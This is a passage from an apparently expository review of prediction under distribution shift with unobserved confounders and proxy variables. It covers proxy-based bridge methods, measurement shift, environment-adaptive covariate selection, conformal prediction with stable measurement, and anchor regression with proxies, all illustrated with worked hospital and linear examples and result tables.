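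Labelled data allow a partial check. With more sources than classes, compatibility restricts the outcomes the sources can have. For example, if half of all patients in a third source struggled to pay and none of those patients had a car, the return rate among patients with severe symptoms would be 0.367, but the bridge would predict 0.5, and the mismatch would reveal the problem. Even if the sources all agree, the mix within a class may differ at hospital Q, and only outcomes from hospital Q can show it. Among 50 of its patients with severe symptoms, about 17 would return if the prediction were right and about 7 if nobody who struggles to pay had a car.

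### Querying proxies and a few outcomes

Rahiminasab and colleagues do use outcomes from the target. Their method, Proximal Quasi-Bayesian Active Learning (PQAL), is meant for settings where every proxy value costs money, such as an expert's time. It works as follows:

1. Train a bridge on labelled source data with the two-stage kernel regression described earlier.
2. Among the remaining cases, find those for which the estimated distribution of the proxy is most uncertain, and ask the expert for their proxy values. For some of them, obtain the outcome as well.
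3. Update the estimated proxy distributions, including the target's.
4. Adjust the bridge to fit the labelled target cases, with penalties for fitting the source data badly, for giving similar target cases different predictions and for moving far from the original bridge.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

Step 2 is supposed to find populations that mix the classes in new ways. Rahiminasab and colleagues prove that it covers every clearly distinct proxy distribution in the pool, assuming the model's uncertainty is high for new distributions and low for combinations of old ones. Step 4 departs from the theory of a fixed bridge, but it also allows the method to correct for a shift within a class.

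In the experiments, each of the two sources supplied 35 cases at the start. The method then made 60 queries, 24 of which came with an outcome. The table shows the mean squared error at the largest shift. "Few-label training" fits an ordinary model to the source data and the labelled target cases. "Fixed bridge" is the method of Tsai and colleagues, which uses the target's proxies but not its outcomes. The oracle has all the target data in the pool.

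| Dataset | Few-label training | Fixed bridge | PQAL | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, continuous proxy | 0.728 | 1.093 | 0.402 | 0.197 |
| Synthetic, categorical proxy | 0.279 | 0.411 | 0.222 | 0.110 |
| Images of shapes (dSprites) | 1.256 | 1.071 | 0.946 | 0.449 |
| Premature infants | 0.086 | 0.110 | 0.067 | 0.066 |
| US census | 0.158 | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

Across five datasets and five degrees of shift, PQAL had the lowest error apart from the oracle in 22 of 25 comparisons. The three exceptions were all at the smallest shift. Its advantage was largest in the first synthetic dataset and much smaller in the census data, where all the methods were fairly close to the oracle. Only the inputs in the infant and census data are real; Rahiminasab and colleagues generated the confounder, the proxy and the outcome.

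The first dataset shows where the improvement comes from. The outcome is Y = (2U − 1)X, X is independent of U, and the proxy is a noisy sine wave of U that repeats four times as U runs from 0 to 1. The U values 0.05 and 0.8 are therefore in the same class, although Y is −0.9X at 0.05 and 0.6X at 0.8. U averages about 0.34 in the sources and 0.8 in the most shifted target. A predictor that ignored the shift would have an error of about 1.02 in that target. The fixed bridge had an error of 1.09, so it gained nothing from its proxies.

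The rank condition also fails in both synthetic datasets. The four-category proxy creates four classes and the continuous proxy creates infinitely many, but there are only two sources. The theorem therefore cannot explain PQAL's results, and the labelled target cases probably account for most of its lead over the fixed bridge. Few-label training had as many labels as PQAL, but it pooled them with 70 source cases that follow a different relation. If all 24 labelled queries came from the target, as the description of the method implies, a straight line fitted to them alone would have an expected error of about 0.2 in the first dataset, which is half of PQAL's error and close to the oracle's. If the relation between X and Y were more complex, 24 labels alone would be less useful and the source data would be more useful.

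Rahiminasab and colleagues also compared ways to choose queries in the two synthetic datasets. Choosing them by uncertainty about the proxy gave the lowest and least variable errors. Choosing the most typical cases increased the error because the model became more confident in a bridge that was wrong for the target.

### Can anyone test whether the proxy is good enough?

Rahiminasab and colleagues suggest a diagnostic called the effective rank. For a fixed x, the analyst estimates the proxy's distribution in each population, stacks the estimates as the rows of a matrix, and counts the singular values that are clearly above zero. The count shows how many populations differ in ways the proxy can detect. In their experiment, the effective rank rose as they gave the proxy more categories.

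A low effective rank is a useful warning, but it does not show which failure caused it. The noisy neighbourhood proxy gives singular values of about 1 and 0.05 for hospitals P and R. In a small sample, 0.05 is hard to distinguish from zero, the value that a proxy unrelated to income would give.

A high effective rank is less informative than it looks. It cannot exceed the number of populations, so with two sources and a target it is at most 3, even if there are 30 classes. It also doesn't reflect differences within a class. In the car example, it is 2 regardless of how many of hospital Q's patients have a car.

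The proof of uniqueness suggests a more direct check, which is whether the target's proxy distribution at x is a weighted combination of the sources' distributions, with negative weights allowed. If it is, all bridges that fit the sources give the same prediction for the target, though this does not establish that the prediction is correct. An analyst can check the condition in the data without knowing the classes. It always holds with a two-category proxy and two sources that differ, but it can fail with three categories, and then the sources do not determine the prediction.

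Completeness is even harder to test. If U is categorical and the analyst knows how many groups there are, the observed frequencies can show whether completeness holds. With two income groups, for example, the shares in poor districts at hospitals P and R (30.9 and 60 per cent) could differ only if the proxy distinguishes the groups and the hospitals mix them differently. But the car example produces the same gap with three groups, and the analyst cannot tell from the data how many there are.

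For continuous variables, *On the Testability of Identification in Some Nonparametric Models With Endogeneity* (Canay, Santos and Shaikh, 2013) proves a general impossibility result about testing completeness. The paper studies instrumental variable regression, where the analyst solves an equation of the same form as the bridge equation. If a test wrongly finds completeness in at most 5 per cent of large samples when completeness fails, it also finds it in at most 5 per cent of large samples when completeness holds, so the test is no better than a random guess. This is because every distribution that satisfies completeness has others arbitrarily close to it that do not, and no sample is large enough to separate them all. According to *Identifying effects of multiple treatments in the presence of unmeasured confounding* (2020), the impossibility would remain even if U were observed.

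The result applies only when the analyst puts almost no restrictions on the distributions. If all the variables are jointly normal, completeness means that a covariance matrix has full rank, which the analyst can check when the variables are observed. *Testability of Instrumental Variables in Additive Nonlinear, Non-Constant Effects Models* (2024) cites a test by Hu and Shiu for another restricted class of models, based on convolutions.

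Freyberger (2017), in *On Completeness and Consistency in Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Models*, examines how far apart the solutions that fit the data can be. Data can provide evidence that they are all close together, even for some distributions where completeness fails, and Freyberger shows how to estimate an upper limit on the distance between them. For prediction, this limit is more useful than knowing whether completeness holds exactly, because a small range of solutions may be good enough. But the limit would not detect the problem with the cars, where the solution is unique and the prediction is still wrong.

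## What if the shift also changes the proxy?

A proxy that is informative about U at hospital P can still mislead at hospital Q if it relates to U differently there. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, Tsai and colleagues, and Rahiminasab and colleagues all rely on the latent shift assumption, which rules this out. In the hospital example, the assumption requires that 80 per cent of the patients who struggle to pay and 20 per cent of the others live in poor districts at every hospital.

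### How proxies change

Recording practice can change abruptly, as it did in October 2015, when American health records switched to a new edition of the International Classification of Diseases. In *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records*, Lee, Yin and Zhang (2023) examined insurance claims from about 1.2 million patients with coronary artery disease and found that some diagnosis codes became roughly twice as frequent after the switch. They translated the old codes into the new edition, but a model trained on records up to 2013 still lost accuracy rapidly between October and December 2015. The model predicted heart failure and stroke, which are also recorded as diagnoses, so the coding of the outcome may have changed too. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* suggests that discharge codes are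 more vulnerable to such policy changes than definitions based on laboratory values.

The instrument that measures a proxy can change too. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, give the example of a hospital that switches to another manufacturer's blood glucose monitor, which adds a constant to every reading. Another example is self-reported weight, which people tend to understate, especially if they are heavy. In their simulations, differences in measurement between the development and the use of a model could distort its predicted risks so much that it was no longer clinically useful. A constant error is easy to miss because it doesn't change how a model with one predictor ranks patients. Sensors also drift even when nobody replaces them. According to Tancev (2021), in *Relevance of Drift Components and Unit-to-Unit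 Variability in the Predictive Maintenance*, drift varies even between low-cost gas sensors of the same type, so recalibrating them all on the same schedule may not be enough.

Sometimes a proxy changes because the people who generate the data change their behaviour. Google Flu Trends used web searches as a proxy for influenza. In February 2013 it was predicting more than double the proportion of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported, according to *The Parable of Google Flu*. Myers reported for PBS NewsHour that the estimates were susceptible to heightened media coverage, which can lead healthy people to search for symptoms.

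Epidemiologists call the stability of a measurement's errors "transportability". *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* explains that food questionnaires often lack it because different groups eat different foods, so a questionnaire developed for one population can't readily be used in another.

### Two explanations for the same records

Suppose hospital Q uses a newer district map, which places a quarter of the patients from poor districts elsewhere, regardless of their income. Among its patients with severe symptoms, the share recorded in poor districts then falls from 76.8 to 57.6 per cent. The bridge from hospitals P and R predicts a return rate of 1.1 minus this share, or 0.524. The true rate is still 0.332, because the map doesn't affect who returns.

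Hospital Q's unlabelled records do show that something other than the income mix must differ. At hospitals P and R, 44 and 60 per cent of patients have severe symptoms, and 26 and 50 per cent live in poor districts. If only the income mix had changed, hospital Q's 76 per cent with severe symptoms would go with 74 per cent in poor districts, but the actual figure is 55.5 per cent. The records do not show what else differs, because a second explanation fits them equally well. In it, the map is the same as before, but other clinics refer their sickest patients to hospital Q.

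| | New district map | Referral of sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
| Share who struggle to pay | 0.9 | 0.59 |
| Severe symptoms (struggle to pay, others) | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.81 and 0.69 |
| Recorded in poor districts (struggle to pay, others) | 0.6 and 0.15 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| All patients with severe symptoms | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| All patients recorded in poor districts | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| All patients with both | 0.438 | 0.438 |
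| Correct prediction with severe symptoms | 0.332 | 0.524 |

The bridge method predicts 0.524 in both cases, which is correct for the referrals but not for the map. Reweighting on hospital Q's symptoms alone gives 0.332 in both cases, which is correct only for the map. An advantage of methods that use the proxy only in the source, such as the eigendecomposition, is that a change in how hospital Q records districts cannot affect their predictions, even though they formally assume a stable proxy. They depend instead on the distribution of the inputs given U staying the same.

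Other methods start from the opposite assumption. *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (2021) addresses "measurement shift", a change in the measurement system, by aligning the distributions of a model's features in the target with those in the source. If hospital Q has poorer patients, this alignment would remove that difference along with any effect of the new map.

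### The proxy as an ordinary input

The simplest way to use a proxy is to add it to the inputs and train in the ordinary way. Zuo and Wang analyse when this helps, using the linear model from the discussion of invariance. The proxy, earlier written X₂, is now W, and the recorded cause is X:

- Y = X + U + e
- W = U − X + v

X, U, e and v are independent, with mean zero and variance one in the source. W depends on X as well as U, so it is not a clean proxy in the earlier sense. But X is recorded, so we can still get a noisy measurement of U by computing X + W = U + v.

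A regression on X alone gives the prediction X. A regression on X and W gives X + 0.5(X + W), because half of the variance of X + W comes from U and half from noise. The table gives the mean squared error of these two predictors in the source and after three shifts.

| Population | X alone | X and the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 2 | 1.5 |
| Mean of U moves from 0 to 2 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Noise with variance 4 added to X | 2 | 1.5 |
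| Noise with variance 4 added to W | 2 | 2.5 |

Leaving out the proxy raises the error in the first three rows, even though the proxy is not a cause of Y. Zuo and Wang offer this as one reason why causal predictors often do worse on real data than ordinarily trained ones, since non-causal inputs can stand in for unrecorded causes.

### When the proxy hurts

In general, let β be the weight that training gives to W, μ₀ the mean of U in the pooled training data and μ its mean in the target. The prediction errors are then

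- U − μ₀ + e, with X alone
- (1 − β)(U − μ₀) − βv + e, with both inputs

Adding the proxy reduces the contribution of U by the factor 1 − β but brings in the proxy's own noise. Comparing the mean squares shows that the proxy hurts exactly when

Var(W) − Var(X) > [2 + (2 − β)(μ − μ₀)²] / β

where the variances are those in the target. In the example β is 0.5. If the mean of U has not moved, the right side is 4, while the difference in variances is 2 in the source. The proxy therefore becomes harmful once its added noise has a variance above 2.

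The rule explains the pattern in the table. A shift in the mean of U raises the right side, so it can only make the proxy more valuable. Noise added to X raises both variances by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice. Only noise added to the proxy can reverse the choice. If some training populations already have a noisy proxy, β is smaller and the proxy has to become even noisier before it does harm.

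If a new instrument adds a constant b to every value of the proxy W, the error of the predictor with both inputs rises to 1.5 + b²/4. This predictor does worse than the one without W once |b| exceeds about 1.4.

### Equal noise, opposite choices

The rule assumes that the variance of U is one in every population, so an analyst can't always apply it, even though the variances of W and X can be estimated from unlabelled data. Zuo and Wang show what happens without this assumption.

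Adding noise with variance 8 to either U or W raises the variance of W from 3 to 11. The variance of X stays at 1, and the covariance of X and W stays at −1. All the variables are normally distributed with mean zero, so X and W have the same joint distribution in both cases, and no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two.

The right choices are nevertheless opposite. U drives both W and Y, so extra variation in U makes W more informative about Y, while extra noise in W makes it less informative. The table compares four predictors, each adding a different multiple of X + W to X.

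| Predictor | Noise added to U | Noise added to W |
|---|---|---|
| X alone | 10 | 2 |
| X + 0.5(X + W), from ordinary training | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| X + 0.9(X + W), best if U changed | 1.9 | 8.3 |
| X + 0.1(X + W), best if W changed | 8.3 | 1.9 |

An analyst who assumes the proxy is stable would attribute the whole change to U and use the third predictor. If the proxy changed instead, that predictor's error is 8.3, about four times the error of a predictor that ignores the proxy.

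More flexible methods face the same limit. Any rule based on unlabelled data must make the same predictions in both populations, since their inputs have the same distribution. The best compromise is a weight of 0.5, and no such rule can achieve an error below 3.5 in both.

Shifts in the mean cause the same problem. If the average of W rises by 4, either the average of U has risen by 4 or the instrument now reads 4 too high. With X alone, the mean squared error is 18 in the first case and 2 in the second, while adding the proxy makes it 5.5 in both.

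Zuo and Wang also prove a condition under which unlabelled data are enough. In linear models where populations differ by shifts in means or added noise, the means and covariances of the inputs determine the best subset if any two changes with the same effect on those means and covariances also have the same effect on the outcome. Changes to recorded causes meet this condition because they are visible in the causes themselves. The condition can fail only through a hidden cause, whose changes are visible only in its proxies.

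Outside knowledge, such as a maintenance record showing that nobody has touched the instrument, could settle whether U or W changed. A few outcomes from the target could also settle it. In the example with variance 8, the variance of Y − X is 10 if U changed and 2 if W changed, so 20 labelled target cases would nearly always be enough to tell which one changed.

### Learning when to keep a proxy

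If different shifts do leave different traces, an analyst can learn from past populations which traces mean trouble. Zuo and Wang propose a method for this, environment-adaptive covariate selection (EACS). It needs labelled data from many populations and works as follows:

1. For each subset of the inputs, fit one predictor to the pooled training data.
2. In each training population, measure every predictor's error and summarise the inputs, for example by their variances and correlations.
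3. Learn a rule that turns the summary into a choice of subset, so as to minimise the average error over the training populations.
4. In the target, compute the summary from unlabelled inputs and apply the rule. A softer version averages the predictors instead of choosing one.

The method needs a batch of target cases, because a single case has no variance or correlation to summarise, but it does not require knowing which inputs are causes. Zuo and Wang prove that with enough training populations, and enough cases in each, the learned rule performs nearly as well on average as the best rule of its type. The proof assumes that the target population comes from the same distribution as the training populations.

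In simulations from the linear model, with shifts in the mean of U and noise added to X or W, the method had an average error of 2.11, compared with 2.29 for always keeping the proxy and 3.38 for always dropping it. When no training population had a disturbed proxy, the method could not learn when to drop the proxy, and its error equalled that of always keeping it. With only five cases per training population and very noisy outcomes, the method did worse than always keeping the proxy (an error of 3.96 against 3.34).

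Another option is to let every coefficient vary with the summary. This fully varying predictor could gradually reduce the weight on a proxy as it gets noisier, whereas EACS can only choose among fixed predictors or average them. But the fully varying predictor has many more quantities to learn, and it must extrapolate if the target's summary lies outside the range of the training populations. The table shows both effects in the same simulated model.

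| Setting | EACS | Fully varying predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Standard setting | 2.11 | 1.81 |
| With 5 irrelevant inputs | 2.14 | 2.35 |
| With 8 irrelevant inputs | 2.15 | 3.02 |
| Training shifts at most half as strong as the largest test shifts | 2.11 | 2.36 |
| No shifts in training | 2.42 | 3.45 |

### Bike rentals and census incomes

Zuo and Wang then tried both approaches on two real datasets. The first has 17,379 hourly records of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. They treated each day as a population and predicted a transformed rental count from temperature, "feels-like" temperature, humidity and wind speed. The second has about 1.66 million census records from 2018. They treated each state as a population and predicted the logarithm of income from 590 columns on age, education, occupation and similar characteristics. The table gives mean squared errors on held-out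 days and states.

| Method | Bike rentals | Census income |
|---|---|---|
| Fully varying predictor | 30.37 | 0.6134 |
| EACS | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Least squares on all inputs | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 47.44 | Not feasible |

On the bike data, EACS had about 4 per cent less error than least squares, and the fully varying predictor had about 13 per cent less error than least squares. This fits the simulations, since the bike data had only four inputs and the training days came from both years. Invariant causal prediction could only predict the average.

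The bike study shows that adapting to the day's weather helps, but it does not show that hidden causes and their proxies are the reason. Zuo and Wang do not say which hidden cause the weather variables might stand in for. For instance, a day's average temperature indicates the season, and the effect of a warm hour on cycling may differ between January and July.

On census income, the two adaptive methods almost tied, and their lead over least squares was small compared with the variation between groups of held-out states. A neural network learned the summaries for this task. When Zuo and Wang replaced them with fixed ones, such as the average age and the share of people in each occupation, the error of EACS barely changed (0.6152), but the error of the fully varying predictor rose to 1.1792.

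Most of the increase came from Alaska, whose summary lay far outside the range of the training states. The fully varying predictor had an error of 24.11 there, compared with 0.89 for EACS and 0.78 for least squares. EACS did slightly worse than least squares, which doesn't adapt, but its fixed predictors kept it from failing as badly as the fully varying predictor. For a hospital unlike any in the training data, this protection may matter more than a flexible method's better average accuracy.

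### Sensors as proxies for the outcome

*Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (Choi, 2026) tests the assumption of stable measurement more directly, using air pollution data. Its proxies measure the outcome itself instead of a hidden confounder. The outcome Y is the carbon monoxide concentration measured by an accurate reference instrument, the proxies W are readings from five cheap sensors, and X is the weather. The source data include all three, but the target data include only W and X.

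Choi assumes that the distribution of W given Y and X is the same in both populations, while pollution and weather may change. This is label shift within each type of weather. The method estimates the change in pollution that best explains the target's sensor readings, then reweights the source data accordingly.

A small example shows how much depends on the assumption. Suppose that in the source, Y has mean zero and variance one, and W equals Y plus independent noise of variance one. In the target, W has the same variance, but its mean has risen from 0 to 2. Choi compares the first two explanations below for this rise, and the third follows from the same model.

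| Assumption | Mean outcome in the target | Prediction at reading w |
|---|---|---|
| Stable measurement: pollution changed | 2 | w/2 + 1 |
| Covariate shift: Y given W is unchanged | 1 | w/2 |
| Sensor error: every reading is 2 too high | 0 | w/2 − 1 |

All three fit the target readings perfectly, so a good fit is no evidence that the sensors are stable.

Choi used conformal prediction, which turns predictions into intervals based on the size of the errors on held-out labelled cases. The intervals should contain the true outcome 90 per cent of the time, and their coverage is the share of outcomes they actually contain. The data are 7,344 hourly observations from an Italian city in 2004 and 2005. The dataset's documentation in the UCI Machine Learning Repository reports evidence of sensor drift.

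For the controlled shifts, Choi selected source and target hours from the same pool according to weather and pollution, so the measurement process does not change between them. The other shifts compare different days or periods. The last column shows coverage when the intervals were calibrated on labelled target days, which the adaptation methods did not have.

| Shift | No adaptation | Covariate shift weighting | Stable measurement | With target labels |
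|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled, weather only | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.896 | – |
| Controlled, weather and pollution | 0.861 | 0.885 | 0.901 | – |
| Weekdays to weekends | 0.867 | 0.887 | 0.894 | 0.892 |
| Spring to autumn 2004 | 0.751 | 0.733 | 0.708 | 0.899 |
| Spring 2004 to spring 2005 | 0.437 | 0.451 | 0.491 | 0.886 |

The method reached its target coverage when weather and pollution both shifted under controlled conditions, although its intervals were about 13 per cent longer than those from covariate shift weighting. It also worked for weekends. Coverage was worse with adaptation than without it between seasons, and the intervals missed the true concentration about half the time between years.

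Sensor drift would produce this pattern. Weekdays and weekends alternate, so ageing affects both groups equally, but the sensors were months older in autumn and about a year older in the second spring. Choi cautions that the results do not establish drift as the cause. The method sorted the weather into only four types, split at 20°C and 50 per cent humidity, so a "cold" hour in spring may be much colder than one in autumn. If temperature affects the sensors, the relation between readings and pollution can change within a type even though the sensors work as before. Other possible causes are a wrong statistical model, dependence between neighbouring hours and too little overlap between the periods.

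Stable measurement is therefore a reasonable assumption for populations that share instruments and a time period, but a risky one across seasons or years. The assumption covers the recorded variables as well as the hardware, so coarse weather categories can violate it even when every sensor works properly. The correction can also reduce coverage when the assumption holds. In one of Choi's calculations, with a weakly informative sensor and 2,000 target readings, estimating the mean and variance of the outcome lowered coverage from 0.90 to 0.839 even when nothing had shifted.

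Recalibrating with labels from the target restored coverage to almost 90 per cent between years, but the intervals were 1.29 units long on the logarithmic scale, compared with 0.48 for the adapted ones. The upper end of an interval that long is about 3.6 times its lower end, so recalibration made the intervals reliable without making the predictor more accurate.

Labelled data from earlier populations offer another way to drop the assumption. *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts* (2026) lets the proxy's bias differ between populations and uses the labelled populations to build a confidence interval for a summary quantity, such as the average outcome, in a new population. To check the intervals, it leaves out each labelled population in turn and treats it as the target. This shows how well the intervals would have worked in the past, but a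 new population can still have a larger bias than any earlier one.

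## What can be promised when the target predictor cannot be identified?

All the adaptation methods so far need some data from the target, even if only unlabelled inputs. But hospital P may have to release a model before it knows who will use it, or hospital Q may record too little to identify Q(Y|X). The alternative is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which involves choosing a set of plausible target populations, called the robustness set, and finding the predictor whose largest error over that set is smallest.

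In the hospital example, suppose the analyst at hospital P knows that patients with severe symptoms return at a rate of 0.3 or 0.9, depending on income, but knows nothing about incomes elsewhere. The return rate for these patients at another hospital could then be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9. The worst-case prediction is 0.5, which has a mean squared error of 0.25 at every hospital, while any other prediction does worse than that at one of the two extremes. The source prediction of 0.791 has an error of 0.165 at hospital P and 0.433 at hospital Q. The worst-case prediction needs no target data and does better than the source prediction at hospital Q, but it does worse if the mix of patients barely changes. It also depends on the robustness set, which the analyst has to choose.

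### Penalising what the proxy can predict

The causal predictor has a worst-case guarantee for shifts in the inputs but not for shifts in U. For linear models, *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (Oberst, Thams and colleagues, 2021) derives a guarantee for shifts in U. It builds on the method in *Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler and colleagues, 2018), which requires the shifting variable to be recorded in the source. The newer method uses a noisy proxy W instead, and neither U nor W has to be available in the target.

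For a predictor bX, let R = Y − bX be the residual. With a single proxy and all variables centred at zero, the method minimises

E[R²] + λ · E[RW]²/E[W²]

The first term is the ordinary squared error. The second is λ times the mean square of the part of the residual that a linear regression on W can predict. If the residual rises or falls with W, it also varies with U, so a shift in U will change the predictor's errors.

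The penalised error is exactly the worst-case error over a set of shifts. Let ρ be the share of the proxy's variance that comes from U. The set then contains every shift that replaces U with a variable ν, independent of the noise terms, such that

E[ν²] ≤ (1 + λρ) · E[U²]

With several hidden variables, the limit becomes the matrix E[UUᵀ] + λ · E[UWᵀ]E[WWᵀ]⁻¹E[WUᵀ], which can allow larger shifts in some directions than in others. The result requires that all relations are linear, that no other variable influences U, and that the proxy noise is independent of everything else. The analyst does not need to know how X, Y and any other hidden variables affect one another. Because the relations are linear, U can take values in the target that never occur in the source, which the earlier support condition ruled out.

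In the earlier linear example, X = U + v and Y = X + U + e, so the predictor bX has residual (2 − b)U + (1 − b)v + e. Moving the mean of U from 0 to 2 raises E[U²] from 1 to 5, so λ = 4 is just enough to cover that shift if U is recorded. The table compares several predictors.

| Predictor | Slope b | Error in the source | Error after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal predictor (λ = −1) | 1 | 2 | 6 |
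| Source regression (λ = 0) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| λ = 4, U recorded | 1.83 | 1.72 | 1.83 |
| λ = 4, proxy with noise variance 1 | 1.75 | 1.63 | 1.88 |
| λ = 4, proxy with noise variance 9 | 1.58 | 1.51 | 2.21 |
| Very large λ | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The causal predictor is at one extreme, because it is the best choice only if U stops varying. The predictor 2X is at the other extreme, because its error does not depend on U. Oberst and colleagues argue that even when such an invariant predictor exists, it may be a poor choice if the shift is likely to be modest.

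The guarantee covers only shifts in U. Under the earlier intervention, which made X independent of U, the predictor with slope 1.83 would have an error of 13.1, more than twice the error of the source regression.

### What one proxy leaves unknown

Noise in the proxy shrinks the robustness set. A proxy with noise variance 1 has ρ = 0.5, so λ = 4 covers values of E[U²] up to 3, compared with 5 for a noiseless proxy. With noise variance 9, ρ is 0.1 and the limit is only 1.4. The penalised error is then 1.58, which an analyst who ignored the noise would take as the worst possible error for E[U²] up to 5. The actual error at E[U²] = 5 is 2.21.

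If ρ were known, the analyst could correct for the noise by using λ/ρ instead of λ. But X, Y and a single proxy do not generally determine ρ. In the linear example with noise variance 1, the same records could come from a world in which W measures the hidden variable perfectly:

- X = 0.5W + noise with variance 1.5
- Y = 1.33X + 0.33W + noise with variance 1.33

All the variances and covariances of X, Y and W are the same as before, but for shifts up to five times the original mean square, the best slope is 1.75 in this world and 1.83 in the original one. Oberst and colleagues give an example with a wider range, where any ρ from 0.06 to 1 fits the data. With λ = 5, the best slope there is 0.43 if the proxy is perfect and about 1.18 if ρ is 0.06.

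One proxy is enough to identify the extreme solution, because noise in the proxy weakens its correlation with the residual but cannot make it zero. In both worlds, 2X is the predictor whose residual is uncorrelated with the hidden variable. Identification fails only for shifts of limited size.

With several hidden variables, even knowing the noise may not be enough. If the proxies measure one hidden variable well and another badly, the robustness set has the wrong shape, and no single λ can correct it. A λ large enough to protect against shifts in the badly measured variable protects more than necessary against shifts in the other, which reduces accuracy.

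### A second proxy and known shifts

A second proxy Z, whose noise is independent of the first proxy's, solves this problem. The new penalty is

λ · E[RW] · E[RZ] / E[WZ]

With one proxy, noise enters the penalty through E[W²]. With two proxies, E[WZ] replaces E[W²], and independent noise does not contribute to it. The penalty then equals the one that a recorded U would give, so the robustness set is again E[ν²] ≤ (1 + λ) · E[U²]. In the linear example, the slope returns to 1.83 however noisy the two proxies are, given enough data.

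Each proxy must reflect every hidden variable that may shift. If W measures only income and Z only education, they amount to one proxy with two components, and the noise in each remains unknown. If neither reflects education, the method gives no extra protection against shifts in education.

Sometimes the analyst can anticipate the shift, for instance from a forecast of next year's patients. Targeted anchor regression then minimises the error for a given mean and variance of U. If the analyst expects the mean of U in the linear example to move to 2, the method returns 1.5X + 1, the best predictor for that target.

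This version can also use proxies if their expected mean and variance in the target are given and the proxies themselves do not change. Using one proxy with noise variance 1 gives the predictor 1.5X + 0.5, which corrects only half of the bias, while using two proxies corrects all of it.

### Simulations and Chinese air pollution

Oberst and colleagues simulated data with three hidden variables and set λ to 5. After a large shift, the two-proxy method had the same error as anchor regression with U recorded. The one-proxy method moved towards ordinary regression as the proxy became noisier. In another simulation, they assumed ρ = 0.4 whatever its true value, so the estimated worst-case error was too low when the proxy was noisier than assumed and too high when it was cleaner. The targeted method did best when the expected shift occurred, but had higher error on the training distribution.

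They then predicted the logarithm of fine-particle pollution in five Chinese cities from hourly weather records. For each city, they tested on each season in turn after training on the other three, which gave 20 scenarios. Temperature was the proxy, and the predictors could not use it in the test season. They chose λ by cross-validation on the training seasons, which gave λ = 0 (ordinary regression) in 11 scenarios and the maximum of 40 in the other nine. The table gives mean squared errors for those nine.

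| Method | Average error | Scenarios better than ordinary regression | Largest improvement | Largest deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.537 | – | – | – |
| Ordinary regression with temperature as an input | 0.536 | 5 | 0.028 | 0.026 |
| One proxy (temperature) | 0.531 | 6 | 0.041 | 0.006 |
| Two noisy copies of temperature | 0.531 | 6 | 0.039 | 0.007 |
| Targeted, temperature | 0.525 | 8 | 0.061 | 0.001 |
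| Targeted, two noisy copies | 0.526 | 7 | 0.059 | 0.001 |

Over all 20 scenarios, the average error was 0.457 for ordinary regression, 0.454 with the penalty (about 1 per cent lower) and 0.450 with targeting (about 2 per cent lower). Neither method raised the error much in any scenario. The targeted method had an advantage because it used the mean and variance of temperature in the test season.

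The study provides little evidence about the benefit of a second proxy. Oberst and colleagues made both proxies by adding independent noise to temperature, but temperature still accounted for 90 per cent of each proxy's variance, so there was little noise to correct. Temperature is also a doubtful proxy for a hidden seasonal factor, because it directly affects relative humidity, which was one of the inputs.

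Gains in intensive care have been similarly sized. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025) predicts a patient's creatinine level 24 hours ahead, using the dataset the patient comes from as the anchor (the recorded variable in the penalty). A non-linear version lowered the mean squared error by about 1 per cent on four unseen datasets and about 3 per cent at a children's intensive care centre.

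### Shifts in directions never seen in training

Anchor regression protects against larger versions of shifts that occur in the training data. If the target may shift in a new direction, the data may not determine even the worst-case error. In *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) study how robust a predictor can still be. A quantity is partially identified when the data narrow it to a range of values but don't determine it exactly. They take the worst-case error over all the models that fit the training data and all the shifts that each model allows.

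Their setting is linear with hidden confounding, but the shifts act on X and leave the confounder's distribution unchanged, so their results do not cover latent shift. The relation between X and Y can still change between populations, because shifting X changes how informative X is about the confounder.

The training populations identify the causal coefficients only in directions in which X shifted between them. In other directions, any coefficient could be correct, so the worst-case error can be infinite unless the analyst assumes a limit on the size of the causal coefficients.

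The linear example shows what follows. Suppose that hospital P is the only source, so the data contain no shifts in X, and that the true causal coefficient of X lies between −2 and 2. If the target adds an independent shift with mean square γ to X, the worst-case error of bX is

1.5 + 2(b − 1.5)² + γ(2 + |b|)²

The first two terms are the error in the source. The last is the error added if the true coefficient has its largest possible size and the opposite sign from b. The best slope is 1.5 when γ = 0 and 0.8 when γ = 0.5. When γ is 1.5 or more, the best slope is zero, so the predictor does not use X.

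Kostin and colleagues prove the general version. For large shifts in new directions, the minimax predictor, which has the lowest worst-case error, gives no weight to the inputs in those directions. They call this abstaining. The predictor still uses the inputs in directions that shifted during training. For smaller new shifts, its weights lie between abstention and ordinary regression. Its worst-case error still grows with the size of the new shift, but more slowly than that of anchor regression or ordinary regression, unless the new directions have no relevant confounding.

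In simulations, anchor regression and the minimax predictor both kept a nearly constant error when the target shifted only in directions seen in training. When it shifted in new directions, every method's error grew, but the minimax predictor's error stayed close to the theoretical lower limit.

They also used gene-expression data from single cells. They predicted the expression of each of 28 genes from that of the three genes most correlated with it. The training data came from undisturbed cells and from cells in which an experiment had switched off one of the three. The test data mixed that intervention with interventions on the other two genes in varying proportions. When the test data contained only the intervention seen in training, anchor regression and a related method did best. Once some interventions were new, both did worse than ordinary regression, and the minimax predictor did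 better than all three, by a margin that grew with the share of new interventions. Real gene regulation need not be linear, so the theory does not guarantee this result.

### Unknown subgroups of a minimum size

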